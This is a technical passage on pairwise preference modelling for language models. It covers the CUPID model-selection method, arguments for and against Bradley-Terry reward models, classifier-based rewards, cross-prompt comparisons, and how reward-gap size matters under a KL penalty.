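*CUPID in the Model Zoo* finds the language model that suits a particular user. The user sees answers from two models to the same prompt and picks one. The method models these choices with the Gaussian likelihood used for robot motions, Thurstone's Case V with a Gaussian process for the utilities. It uses only pairs, and it scores whole language models instead of single answers.

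The main experiment used 25 OpenAI models and four types of simulated user, with five runs for each type. CUPID ended with a suitable model in every run. Of two baselines that use the Bradley-Terry model, one did so in 0 to 33 per cent of runs and the other in 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of user. In a study with 51 people, CUPID's recommendations were cheaper than those of a baseline modelled on Chatbot Arena, and participants rated their quality as similar or better.

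These results provide little evidence for choosing between Gaussian and Gumbel noise, because no version of CUPID replaced the normal curve with the logistic one. CUPID also uses information about the models' properties and prices, chooses its comparisons strategically and accepts hints in plain language, although it succeeded in every run without the hints. Its other features more likely explain its success than the shape of the noise does.

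### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

When the data are pairs and the noise is the same for every answer, a developer gains almost nothing by using a Gaussian likelihood instead of the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes little computation. A more flexible likelihood, such as the ordinal model's, can do better, but only by a percentage point or two in the most direct comparison.

In defence of Bradley-Terry reward models, Sun and colleagues prove that one built on a neural network recovers the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, even if each answer appears only once. The proof assumes that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of known features of the text and that training comes close to the best possible fit. As in Petriconi and colleagues' study of slot machines, the estimates are least reliable when one option is almost never chosen.

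They also argue that many uses of a reward model only require it to rank answers correctly. If a system writes ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, any reward function that ranks them in the same order will select the same answer. By this standard, Bradley-Terry is sufficient but not necessary. They propose labelling every chosen answer a winner and every rejected one a loser, training a classifier on single answers, and using its output as the reward. The classifier can be almost any standard one. This does not solve the problem with the colours, because red wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and blue wins 60, so the classifier also gives red the higher reward.

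Sun and colleagues tested the classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. They report that the classifiers worked well across a range of conditions. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is therefore a convenient choice, but not the only one that can rank answers well.

Their further proposal, to have people compare answers to different prompts, has a weaker basis. They prove that under certain conditions annotators make fewer mistakes this way, because the differences in quality are larger on average. If the utilities of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the averages for different prompts also have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is standard logistic, annotators would label about 73 per cent of pairs correctly within a prompt and 78 per cent across prompts. (The paper prints 67.5 per cent for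 the first case, which does not follow from its own formula.) But easy comparisons give less information about the size of the gap in quality, and the Fisher information about the gap in each pair falls by about a sixth. Comparisons across prompts place answers to different prompts on one scale, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do, but people may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a translation.

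The argument that order is enough does not apply when training penalises the model for moving away from the original model. Two reward functions can then put the answers in the same order but produce different language models, because the size of the reward gaps matters. If the original model gives two answers equal probability and the penalty weight β is 1, a reward gap of 1 raises the better answer's probability to 73 per cent, while a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.
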